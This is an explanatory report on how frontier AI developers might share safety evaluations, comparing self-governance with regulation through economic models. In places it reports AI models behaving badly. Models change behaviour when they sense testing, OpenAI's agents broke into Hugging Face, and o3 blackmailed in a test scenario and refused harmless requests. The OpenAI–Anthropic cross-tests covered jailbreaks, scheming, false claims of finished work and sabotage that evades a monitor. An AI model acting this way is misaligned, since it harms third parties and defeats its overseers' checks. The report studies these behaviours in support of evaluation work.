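# Self-governance and external regulation of shared safety evaluation among frontier AI developers

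## What shared safety evaluation is and who would have to agree to it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each tests its models for dangers before release, mostly alone. Shared safety evaluation is testing of models or of companies' safety practices in which several developers share methods, costs, results or evaluators. Developers can arrange this among themselves, or a public authority can impose it on them. How well a voluntary arrangement works depends partly on how many developers have to agree, which ranges from five to more than a dozen depending on what counts as "frontier".

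### What an evaluation tests

Most evaluations involve giving a model questions or scenarios and analysing what it does. Some measure capability, such as how much a model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things outside the assigned task. Some evaluations assess the company's safety procedures rather than the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains how developers might act on the results. A developer that finds strong hacking ability might make the model refuse certain requests from the general public, and one that finds lying might disclose it or postpone the release.

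*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit can do both. A qualified outsider examines a company's records, technology and claims and gives assurance that they are accurate or meet a standard. Verification is important for agreements between rivals, who have little reason to trust each other's promises to test if nobody can confirm that the tests took place. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors mostly evaluate and seldom verify, partly because developers' safety claims are too vague to check.

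Even a well-run test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results much beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Testing methods keep changing too, so developers that agreed on a common test would have to agree again each time it went out of date. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

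### What developers could share

The least demanding form of shared evaluation is using common methods. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations and covers conflicts of interest. Developers could also adopt common tests voluntarily and split the cost of evaluation. Philanthropy and individual developers currently fund most outside assessment, and Brundage and colleagues list an industry-wide levy as one alternative.

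Two frontier developers already share an evaluator in a limited sense. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR would also assess its largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But METR deals with each company separately, and the two developers have made no commitments to each other.

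Developers could instead test one another's models directly, which is called cross-testing. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) reported that in a survey of 51 experts, having one lab scrutinize another was among the least popular proposals, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents from the labs rated it higher (1.2) than academics (0.3) or people from civil society (0.2) did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

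Results are more sensitive. A developer could tell its rivals that a model had failed a test, or tell only an intermediary. The most demanding step is to share consequences, so that when one company's model fails a test, the others must act too.

### Why developers might share, and why they hold back

One reason to share safety evaluation is to avoid duplicating work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each run an in-house programme that combines automated tests with some form of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards. Few testers work outside the companies, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably have a few hundred full-time staff in total. If every developer negotiates its own tests with these groups, a fair amount of work is presumably duplicated.

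A second reason for shared evaluation is that it makes developers' safety claims easier to compare. Without common tests, a customer or government cannot easily tell whether "low risk" means the same thing at two companies. Less careful developers can then make similar claims to careful ones while spending less on safety. An evaluator that works with several companies can also spot a problem that recurs across their models and pass a fix from one developer to the others.

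An accident at one developer can also bring obligations for others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the disclosure prompted a wave of similar admissions. That September, amid an intense debate about regulation, six companies, including Nvidia, which is primarily a chip maker, signed a White House document that committed them to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The consequences are not equal, though. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and some 80 other incidents. A company can reasonably expect to suffer more from its own accidents than from those of other companies, and it benefits from other companies' testing whether or not it contributes any, which creates a free-rider problem.

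Concerns about trade secrets and security weigh against all this, because a thorough evaluation requires deep access. Depending on the evaluation, the four evaluators that OpenAI signed up can receive unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. Every outsider who holds such material gives thieves another target, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that auditors can defend themselves as well as the top labs can. They suggest borrowing security practices from governments, for example by letting auditors view a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) only in a room cut off from any network.

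Rivalry makes evaluation results harder to share than methods. When a developer reports that its model has a dangerous capability, competitors can also learn that a commercially useful capability is within reach. If failed tests trigger pauses, the leading developer might dishonestly provoke a pause to hold back its competitors, and a lagging developer might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

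The legal risk is mostly antitrust. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Competitors who agree to stop developing a product clearly risk breaking both, and US courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett think developers could reduce this risk by making separate commitments and communicating through an auditor. They say they are not antitrust experts, so lawyers would need to assess the suggestion.

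### From voluntary pauses to a legal duty

*Coordinated pausing* is an early proposal that one developer's test results should bind the rest. When it appeared, a few developers had begun to let outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities, but nobody had settled what should happen if a model failed. Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a frontier model fails an evaluator's tests, its developer would pause, and other developers would receive notice and pause work on similar models. The first developer would investigate, perhaps with outside help, and add safeguards. Work would resume once the model met a safety threshold. A pause would cover training, deployment and the publication of related research, and developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use.

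The paper sets out four versions of this scheme:

1. In voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing. They publish test results, and public pressure does the rest. Whistleblowers are the main way of finding out whether a developer has complied.
2. In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another. A third party runs the tests, the developers monitor each other, and a breach brings contractual penalties. An independent arbitrator settles disputes.
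3. With a mutual auditor, every participant hires the same evaluator, which tests all their models and tells the others when one fails.
4. Under pausing requirements, the law obliges developers to commission tests and to pause after a failure. A regulator can investigate and impose fines.

Across this range, the power to restart work moves from each developer alone to the developers as a group, then to the auditor, and finally to the regulator. Compliance should become more reliable in roughly that order, but the arrangement also becomes harder to set up. Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last. They note that under a pausing agreement, a developer could still decide to carry on and pay the penalty. They consider the mutual auditor close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, provided that developers trust the auditor and their main competitors join. They also think the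 law should eventually require pauses. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence supports the scheme's benefits. Any real agreement would also have to define "dangerous" and "similar" models, which they leave open.

The first three versions are broadly forms of self-governance, meaning that the developers, or a body they control, make, monitor and enforce the rules. The mutual auditor fits this definition less neatly because developers do not control its verdicts, but it has only the authority they have agreed to give it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, is a clear example of self-governance. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it.

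External regulation means rules that a public authority can impose and enforce whether or not a developer agrees. For example, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with the state, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law counts developers as large only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, which may be too little to deter violations.

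Supervised self-regulation lies between self-governance and external regulation. An industry body writes and enforces the rules, while a public authority oversees it and can overrule it. FINRA regulates US brokers this way under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exploring a body on that model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three are pressing ahead without government oversight. Without a supervisor, the result would be self-governance, even if the body resembled FINRA in other ways.

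### How many developers there are

Counting frontier developers by computing power gives the shortest list. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five developers that the research group believes have the most, all of them American. Epoch AI says that leading Chinese labs are also frontier developers in principle, because they compete on capability with fewer resources, but that it has left them out so far mainly because it knows the US industry better.

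Membership lists are similar in length but don't name all the same companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies met US officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss carrying out September's White House Accord. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also listed six companies in mid-2025. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are on both lists and on Epoch AI's.

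A definition based on capability includes more developers. Brundage and colleagues count any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, and the Forum uses a similar twelve-month rule for models. At least one Chinese developer looks likely to qualify. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to copy) on its index of cyber capability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This evidence is only suggestive, because cyber skill is just one part of general capability. Adding the six Chinese companies that Epoch AI chose as among the most notable when it studied job postings gives a rough total of eleven. The total would be thirteen with Tencent and Xiaomi, whose models ranked among the ten most used on the developer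 marketplace OpenRouter at one point in July, according to Fortune (2026).

Lawmakers tend to prefer a threshold of training computation, which is easier to administer. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI identified 33 models from twelve developers above that threshold, in a list that stops in mid-2025.

| Basis of the count | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Most computing power, US only (Epoch AI, September 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 5 |
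| White House Accord (CNA, December 2026) | The same companies or their parents, plus Nvidia | 6 |
| Industry association (Frontier Model Forum, mid-2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft | 6 |
| The first row plus notable Chinese developers | Adds DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, Alibaba | 11 |
| A model above 10²⁵ operations (Epoch AI, mid-2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Huawei, Aramco | 12 |

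The last row shows that computation can be a crude proxy. It includes Aramco, the Saudi oil company, but leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot. A threshold also covers more models each year unless lawmakers raise it. New York set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Only two models on the mid-2025 list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, had numerical estimates above that. Epoch AI could not give a figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3.

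As of December 2026, an American scheme would need the agreement of roughly five developers, but about eleven could probably build something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that worries about China catching up during a pause were overblown, since Chinese companies were behind and had weaker incentives to build frontier models. That argument is much weaker now that Chinese models are, according to Fortune, competitive with American ones on capability and far cheaper.

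Bringing in the other six would change an agreement's terms as well as its size. A developer can withdraw a closed model from its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so a promise to restrict access after a failed test means little for an open-weight model. Testing between the US and China is also difficult. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that a third party had tested before release. China's data laws can keep foreign auditors from examining systems remotely, and US export controls and investment reviews can block Chinese access to US systems.

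## How cost and enforceability change as developers are added

Economists and political scientists have studied the effect of group size since the 1960s, and their theories support the intuition that a smaller agreement is cheaper to run and easier to enforce only under certain conditions. Whether an agreement among the five American developers with the most computing power would have these advantages over one that also covers six Chinese companies depends largely on how easily members can spot cheating and whether they can deny cheats the benefits.

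### Why large groups contribute too little

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to a common assumption. If a group achieves something that all its members enjoy, a member who did nothing enjoys it too, so each does best to leave the work to the others. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it. Olson concluded that a large group will not further its common interest unless someone coerces the members or offers each of them a separate incentive to contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

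Olson found that members of small groups may well contribute voluntarily, but usually stop short of the amount that would be best for the group. Three developers might therefore do some testing that benefits all of them, but less than they would jointly want. The shortfall should be larger with twelve developers, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own testing.

This reasoning is simplest when the members are equal, which AI developers are not. Olson noticed a surprising tendency in small groups for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning that the largest members carry a disproportionate share of the cost. Suppose an evaluation costs 1 and brings benefits worth 2 to the industry. A developer that receives more than half of those benefits gains from paying for the evaluation even if nobody else contributes. Twelve developers, one of them very large, may therefore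 test more than four equal developers would. But the large developer pays only for the tests that suit it, and the others have little say.

A coalition can play the same role as one very large developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a subgroup of a large group may gain even if only its own members contribute. With the same figures and twelve equal developers, seven contributors would each get back about 1.17 for every 1 they spent, and the other five would each get the same 1.17 without spending anything. The seven could sensibly go ahead, but each would prefer to be among the five that don't contribute.

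Small groups can also cooperate at outsiders' expense. Olson listed cartels, along with labour unions and farm organisations, among the groups that people expect to further their members' common interests. If three developers know each other well enough to enforce a strict test, they can probably also agree on a lenient one, or on one so expensive that newcomers can't afford it. Antitrust law limits such agreements, but even an honest group will aim for the amount of testing that is best for its members, which may be too little for everyone else.

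### What shared testing costs

James Buchanan's 1965 paper on clubs deals with goods, such as swimming pools, that lie between the purely private, which one person or family uses alone, and the purely public. As the educational series Essential Scholars (2023) explains, each member pays less when there are more members, so there is a best number of members for a pool of a given size and a best pool size for a given number of members. Buchanan solved for membership and pool size together.

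A common evaluator could be a club good in this sense, because the developers that pay for it can refuse to let others use its staff, test sets or certificate. The alternative is cross-testing, in which each developer tests every other. If each review costs c, cross-testing among n developers takes n(n − 1) reviews and costs n(n − 1)c. A common evaluator reviews each developer once but also has a fixed cost F for permanent staff, secure facilities and test design, so it costs F + nc. The figures below compare the two using invented values of c = 1 and F = 20.

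| Illustrative cost | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tests every other, total | 6 | 30 | 132 |
| Common evaluator, total | 23 | 26 | 32 |
| Each tests every other, per developer | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Common evaluator, per developer | 7.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

With these figures, the common evaluator becomes cheaper once there are six developers. That threshold falls to four if the fixed cost, F, is 5 and rises to twelve if F is 100. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of F for frontier AI.

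Each developer could also test only the next one on a rota. Twelve reviews would then cover twelve developers at a total cost of 12, which is lower than under either scheme. The fast rise in cost therefore comes from full cross-testing rather than from the size of the group. But under a rota each model would get only one competitor's verdict, and a developer that disliked its verdict could plausibly blame the competitor.

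Security risks follow a similar pattern. If twelve developers all test one another, they expose sensitive material to outsiders 132 times. A common evaluator cuts that to twelve, but anyone who broke into it could steal from all twelve developers at once.

Crowding limits the size of a club. If the evaluator's staff stays the same, each new member makes the others wait longer for their reviews. Suppose this delay adds 0.5 to each other member's cost. The cost per developer is then lowest with six members, at 6.8, compared with 8.7 with three and 8.2 with twelve. The evaluator could hire more people, but qualified testers are scarce, and in the short run it would probably have to hire them from other evaluators or from the developers.

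The club model fits the evaluator better than the safety it produces. Members can keep outsiders from using their certificate, but not from benefiting when members' models become safer, and they can't protect themselves from the consequences of an accident elsewhere. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, Olson distinguished exclusive clubs from inclusive ones, which place no limits on membership. Developers have some reason to prefer an exclusive club, because customers value a certificate more when few companies hold it, but the public would rather the club include careless developers.

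### Whether developers keep their promises

A developer that has agreed to test thoroughly can save money and time by testing less thoroughly than it promised. Taylor's *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* contrasts two old ways of thinking about such promises. Thomas Hobbes in effect treated the problem as a single encounter, in which each side does best to cheat. In David Hume's account, people deal with each other repeatedly, and how heavily they discount future benefits affects whether they cooperate. Hume also recognised that group size matters, which Taylor regards as a partial anticipation of Olson.

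A second example combines patience and group size. In each round, which might be one generation of models, every developer is supposed to pay k to evaluate its model properly. Each proper evaluation produces benefits worth rk, which all n developers share equally. The multiplier r is greater than 1, so the group gains from every evaluation, but less than n, so the developer that pays gets back less than it spent.

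A developer that cheats saves k but loses rk/n, its share of the benefit its contribution would have produced. Its net gain per round is Ak, where A = 1 − r/n. The others detect the cheating with probability q in each round, and once they do, everyone stops cooperating for good. Each developer then loses the (r − 1)k per round that it was earning from full cooperation.

Let δ (delta) be the weight that a developer gives to the next round's benefits compared with this round's, where 0 means that it ignores the future and 1 means that it values both rounds equally. All future cooperation is then worth δ(r − 1)k/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if q times that amount is at least as large as the immediate gain, Ak. Rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

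δ ≥ A / (A + (r − 1)q), where A = 1 − r/n

With r = 2 and q = 0.25, the threshold is 0.57 for three developers, 0.73 for six and 0.77 for twelve. Members of larger groups must be more patient, as Olson's theory suggests. But most of the increase comes between three and six developers, and the threshold does not exceed 0.80 however many join.

The probability of detection, q, matters at least as much as the number of developers. Three developers that catch a cheat in only one round out of ten have a threshold of 0.77, so they need exactly as much patience as twelve developers that catch a cheat in one round out of four. This is a reason to doubt that a small group can rely on trust in place of monitoring. This comparison may also understate the difficulty for large groups, because q could fall as members are added and each assumes that somebody else is watching.

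Any such agreement is most vulnerable to a low δ, the weight a developer gives to the future. δ will be low for a developer that is running out of money, and for one that expects to build a decisive lead before the next round, since it won't need its rivals' cooperation afterwards.

### When more members make cooperation easier

So far the illustration has assumed that an evaluation has a fixed total benefit, so each developer gets less as more are added. Some benefits work like that. If a good safety record attracts a certain number of new customers to the industry, each company gets fewer of them when there are more companies.

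Any number of developers can use knowledge, such as the fix for a shared flaw, without leaving less of it for the others. Reputation can work the same way. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation. A similar fear helped persuade American nuclear operators to set up a common safety institute after the 1979 accident.

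Suppose each proper evaluation is worth two thirds of k to every developer, however many there are. The case with three developers is unchanged. As the group grows, the gain from cheating stays at a third of k, but each member's benefit from full cooperation rises from k per round with three developers to 3k with six and 7k with twelve, so the threshold falls.

| Minimum weight on the future (δ), illustrative | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
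|---|---|---|---|
| Members split a fixed benefit, q = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Members split a fixed benefit, q = 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Every member gets the full benefit, q = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Size alone therefore doesn't decide whether an agreement can hold. The last row is too optimistic, though, because it relies on a threat that a large group would be unlikely to carry out. If one of twelve developers cheats and the other eleven keep cooperating, each of the eleven still gains about 6.3k per round, whereas they gain nothing if they stop in protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when part of a large group free rides, the rest can't punish it by refusing to cooperate without harming their own interests.

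A threat to punish cheating is more believable when the punishment falls only on the developer that cheats. The other developers lose little if they can cut it off from shared test results or from a certificate that customers value. This is much easier with club goods, which members can withhold from others, than with a common reputation, which the cheating developer keeps benefiting from until an accident ruins it for everyone.

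### Rules that groups make for themselves

Ostrom's own work challenged the view that only outside coercion can solve these problems. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some for centuries. Those that lasted shared several design principles. They had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource. Their rules suited local conditions, and the people subject to the rules could help change them. Monitors were members of the group or answered to it, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and members could settle disputes cheaply. Governments accepted the communities' right to organise.

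The small initial penalties are important because evaluators make mistakes. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing each honest developer in a given round. The chance of at least one false accusation in that round is then 14 per cent with three developers, 26 per cent with six and 46 per cent with twelve. If any accusation ended all cooperation, a group of twelve would probably collapse within two rounds even if nobody cheated. A warning and a repeat test would do far less damage.

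Ostrom's last principle is that when a resource is part of a larger system, lasting arrangements nest small groups within bigger ones. Twelve developers could follow it by forming two groups of six, perhaps one American and one Chinese, that each police their own members and deal with each other through representatives. Full cross-testing within the groups would take 60 reviews, instead of 132 across all twelve developers. The two groups would still have to trust each other's monitoring, which would be the hardest part if one were American and the other Chinese.

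It is unclear how well lessons from fisheries carry over to AI. Fishers who empty a lake lose their own livelihood, and they usually expect their children to fish there too. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the industry, and developers have dealt with each other for only a few years.

### More competitors in a race

Cheating may help a developer win the race to build the first very powerful AI, as well as save it money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this race with n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

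Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill counts for more than risk-taking.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each will cut its safety level, s, until a slightly better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk of disaster. They settle at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ is at least en. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the disaster it would cause if it won.

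For example, with µ = 3 and e = 1, three teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero, but the formulas give a risk of 50 per cent with six teams and 75 per cent with twelve. If instead all the teams know each other's capabilities, the risks are 40 per cent with three teams, 60 per cent with six and 77 per cent with twelve.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. The exception seems minor, because under the formulas with e = 1, six teams are safer than three only when the risk is already below 1 per cent.

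The effect of information is more troubling for shared evaluation, since developers can learn from test results how capable their rivals are. In the example with three teams, making capabilities public raises the risk from zero to 40 per cent. An evaluator that reported only whether a model met the standard would reveal less than one that published scores. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Their model leaves out agreements and assumes a single race with a single winner, so it is more useful for understanding what happens if cooperation fails than for predicting whether it will.

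### What a regulator changes

A public authority can punish a developer for cheating without giving up anything itself. If a regulator detects cheating with probability q and imposes a fine P, a developer gains nothing by cheating as long as qP ≥ (1 − r/n)k. This condition doesn't depend on how much the developer values the future, so a large enough fine deters even a very impatient developer, at least if it has to pay promptly. With r = 2 and q = 0.25, the fine must be at least 1.3k for three developers, 2.7k for six and 3.3k for twelve, and it never has to exceed 4k for any number of developers.

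This is less modest than it sounds, because k includes the cost of releasing a product later. With twelve developers and the same chance of detection, the RAISE Act's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would deter cheating only if proper evaluation cost less than about $300,000. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in nearly $1.4 million a day, so a short delay could easily matter more to it than the fine. Very large fines have less deterrent effect on companies that could never pay them. Trout notes that companies similarly have less reason to avoid causing harm when they don't have enough assets to cover it.

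The other advantage of a regulator is that it can make a careless developer test its models, whereas a voluntary group can expel the developer but can't require testing. A regulator can do this only within its jurisdiction, and it may struggle to enforce testing on a foreign company that publishes its model's weights and has no local office.

However, regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues observe in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that private industry has much of the relevant expertise. Rival developers might notice a shortcut that an official would miss. If the regulator's chance of detecting a shortcut were 5 per cent instead of 25, the necessary fine for twelve developers would rise from 3.3k to nearly 17k.

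Regulators can also be slow. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a government agency would keep up with a technology it would probably have to use in its own work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, yet as of early 2025 the bureau was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems.

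A regulator could also be captured by the companies it oversees, because officials who depend on companies for technical knowledge tend to defer to them, even without corruption. Ball is at least as concerned about capture by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions on useful products. The danger of capture is real, but it is not a strong argument for self-governance, because developers would already control the body overseeing them.

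Errors do harm under any system, and a regulator's errors are also legally binding. If a regulator has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly fining an honest developer in each round, the fine needed to deter cheating among twelve developers rises from 3.3k to 4.2k, and an honest developer loses about 0.2k per round on average.

Small companies are likely to find compliance hardest because much of the cost doesn't shrink with company size. Ball points out that a fixed threshold for "frontier" models eventually covers small companies that may not be able to comply. Lawmakers can partly address this by regulating companies above a certain size instead of models above a certain threshold. But small companies can also build dangerous models, so exempting them leaves a gap in coverage.

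### How the threat of law supports self-governance

A government can influence developers before it regulates them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, a regulator tries persuasion, which it hopes will settle most cases. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and at the top it can suspend or revoke the company's licence. Persuasion works better when the company knows those penalties exist. They apply the same idea to whole industries. The government lets an industry regulate itself at first and imposes stricter controls if that fails.

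For AI developers, this means a backstop can be useful even if it seldom acts. It needs the legal power to do something a developer would really mind, such as blocking a release, and enough information to know when to use that power. A government that has publicly ruled out legislation has given up its strongest sanctions.

Companies may also restrain themselves to keep a law from passing. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Consumers in their model can lobby for a law, but organising is expensive. If companies voluntarily improve enough, consumers decide that lobbying isn't worth the expense. Both sides can end up better off, because the companies have improved and nobody has paid for lobbying. The companies can still do less than the law would have required.

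Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat was greater. This is decent evidence that the threat matters, although chemical releases are much easier to measure than how carefully a company has tested an AI model.

The threat of legislation also tends to restrain each developer less as the number of developers grows. Every developer benefits if the industry forestalls a law, including those that did nothing to prevent it, so the free-rider problem arises here too. In an industry of three, a developer can expect that its own misconduct might bring on legislation, but in an industry of a hundred it usually can't. A sufficiently alarming accident could still prompt a law in an industry of any size.

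The same argument also suggests a weakness in self-governance. If developers behave well mainly because they fear a law, a voluntary agreement that persuades legislators to drop a bill may also weaken the developers' reason to follow the agreement.

### Private regulators or public principles

Ball and Schuett et al. start from roughly the same observation, that the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in industry, but they disagree about who should use that expertise.

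Ball would let private bodies write the standards. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each developer could choose one to audit it every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection is the kind of separate incentive Olson thought large groups needed. Competition between the private bodies is supposed to keep costs down and encourage new methods of oversight.

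Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a body's licence after serious misconduct, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to avoid a lax regulator. He admits that the penalty is blunt. It would punish careful developers along with careless ones, and a commission might well hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure. Joining is also optional, so a developer that isn't much afraid of lawsuits could stay out.

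Schuett and colleagues would give a public regulator the main role because they don't think policymakers should rely on self-regulation. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, an accident could cause outsiders more damage than the developer could pay for, and a democratic government should have a say over a technology that may transform society. These problems remain when the group is small. For example, three developers that cooperate perfectly may still accept more risk than the public would.

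The regulator would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, let developers work out how to comply, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improved. Schuett and colleagues argue that officials can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed instructions. But a principle is harder to enforce than a rule, because the regulator and the company can disagree about whether the company broke it. In the illustration, q would be low in the early years, when the risks are also least understood.

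One possible tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer writes the case and an independent party reviews it, so it can serve both the company's own board and a regulator. This uses what developers know about their systems, but the reviewer's job is still difficult. The paper acknowledges that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, and that critics say they give false assurance.

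Schuett and colleagues explain more convincingly why a public authority is necessary, but Ball is more convincing about why it might do the job badly. Their proposals also overlap. Ball's private bodies get all their authority from a public commission, and Schuett and colleagues want independent third parties to help the regulator evaluate models and audit companies. Neither plan leaves developers to govern themselves, and both depend on a government willing to use its powers.

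### Four tests for the cases

The theories and illustrations suggest four questions to ask of any real arrangement, whether it covers two developers or thousands of companies.

1. **Detection.** If a developer skips or weakens an evaluation, how likely is someone else to find out?
2. **Sanction.** What would the developer lose, and is that more than it gained, including the value of an earlier release? It also matters whether those who impose the penalty would hurt themselves by doing so.
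3. **Coverage of non-members.** Can the arrangement reach developers that refuse to join or later leave, and how dangerous are the models that it can't reach?
4. **Cost.** What do evaluation and enforcement cost in money, delay and exposure of secrets, and how does the cost per developer change as more of them join?

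## Two developers test each other: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings on 27 August. They did this voluntarily, and each company designed and scored the tests it ran.

### What each company tested

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

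All six models were already commercially available, and the testers reached them through the public API, the interface that outside programmers use to send requests. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. Otherwise the testers had roughly the same access as paying customers. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, which didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best.

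Anthropic mostly studied how the models behaved in long simulated situations. Starting from 250 short instructions, one version of Claude invented the setting and played the user, and another scored the results. The scores for harmful requests are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic also tested for flattery, unprompted whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

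OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed their standing instructions when a user tried to override them, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It also measured how often the models invented facts and how often they schemed, for example by breaking a promise or claiming to have finished an impossible task.

### What the tests found

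The results are now mainly of historical interest. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1, a successor to Opus 4. By October 2026, Anthropic was selling Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI was bringing GPT-6 to ChatGPT, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but saw worrying behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests, including recipes for improvised bombs and advice on attacking sporting events, often after a simple direct request. The o3 model matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests but was overcautious, clearly refusing harmless requests in about 4 per cent of a set of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for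 Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had modified the scenario for those two models, so their figures can't be compared with those of other models.

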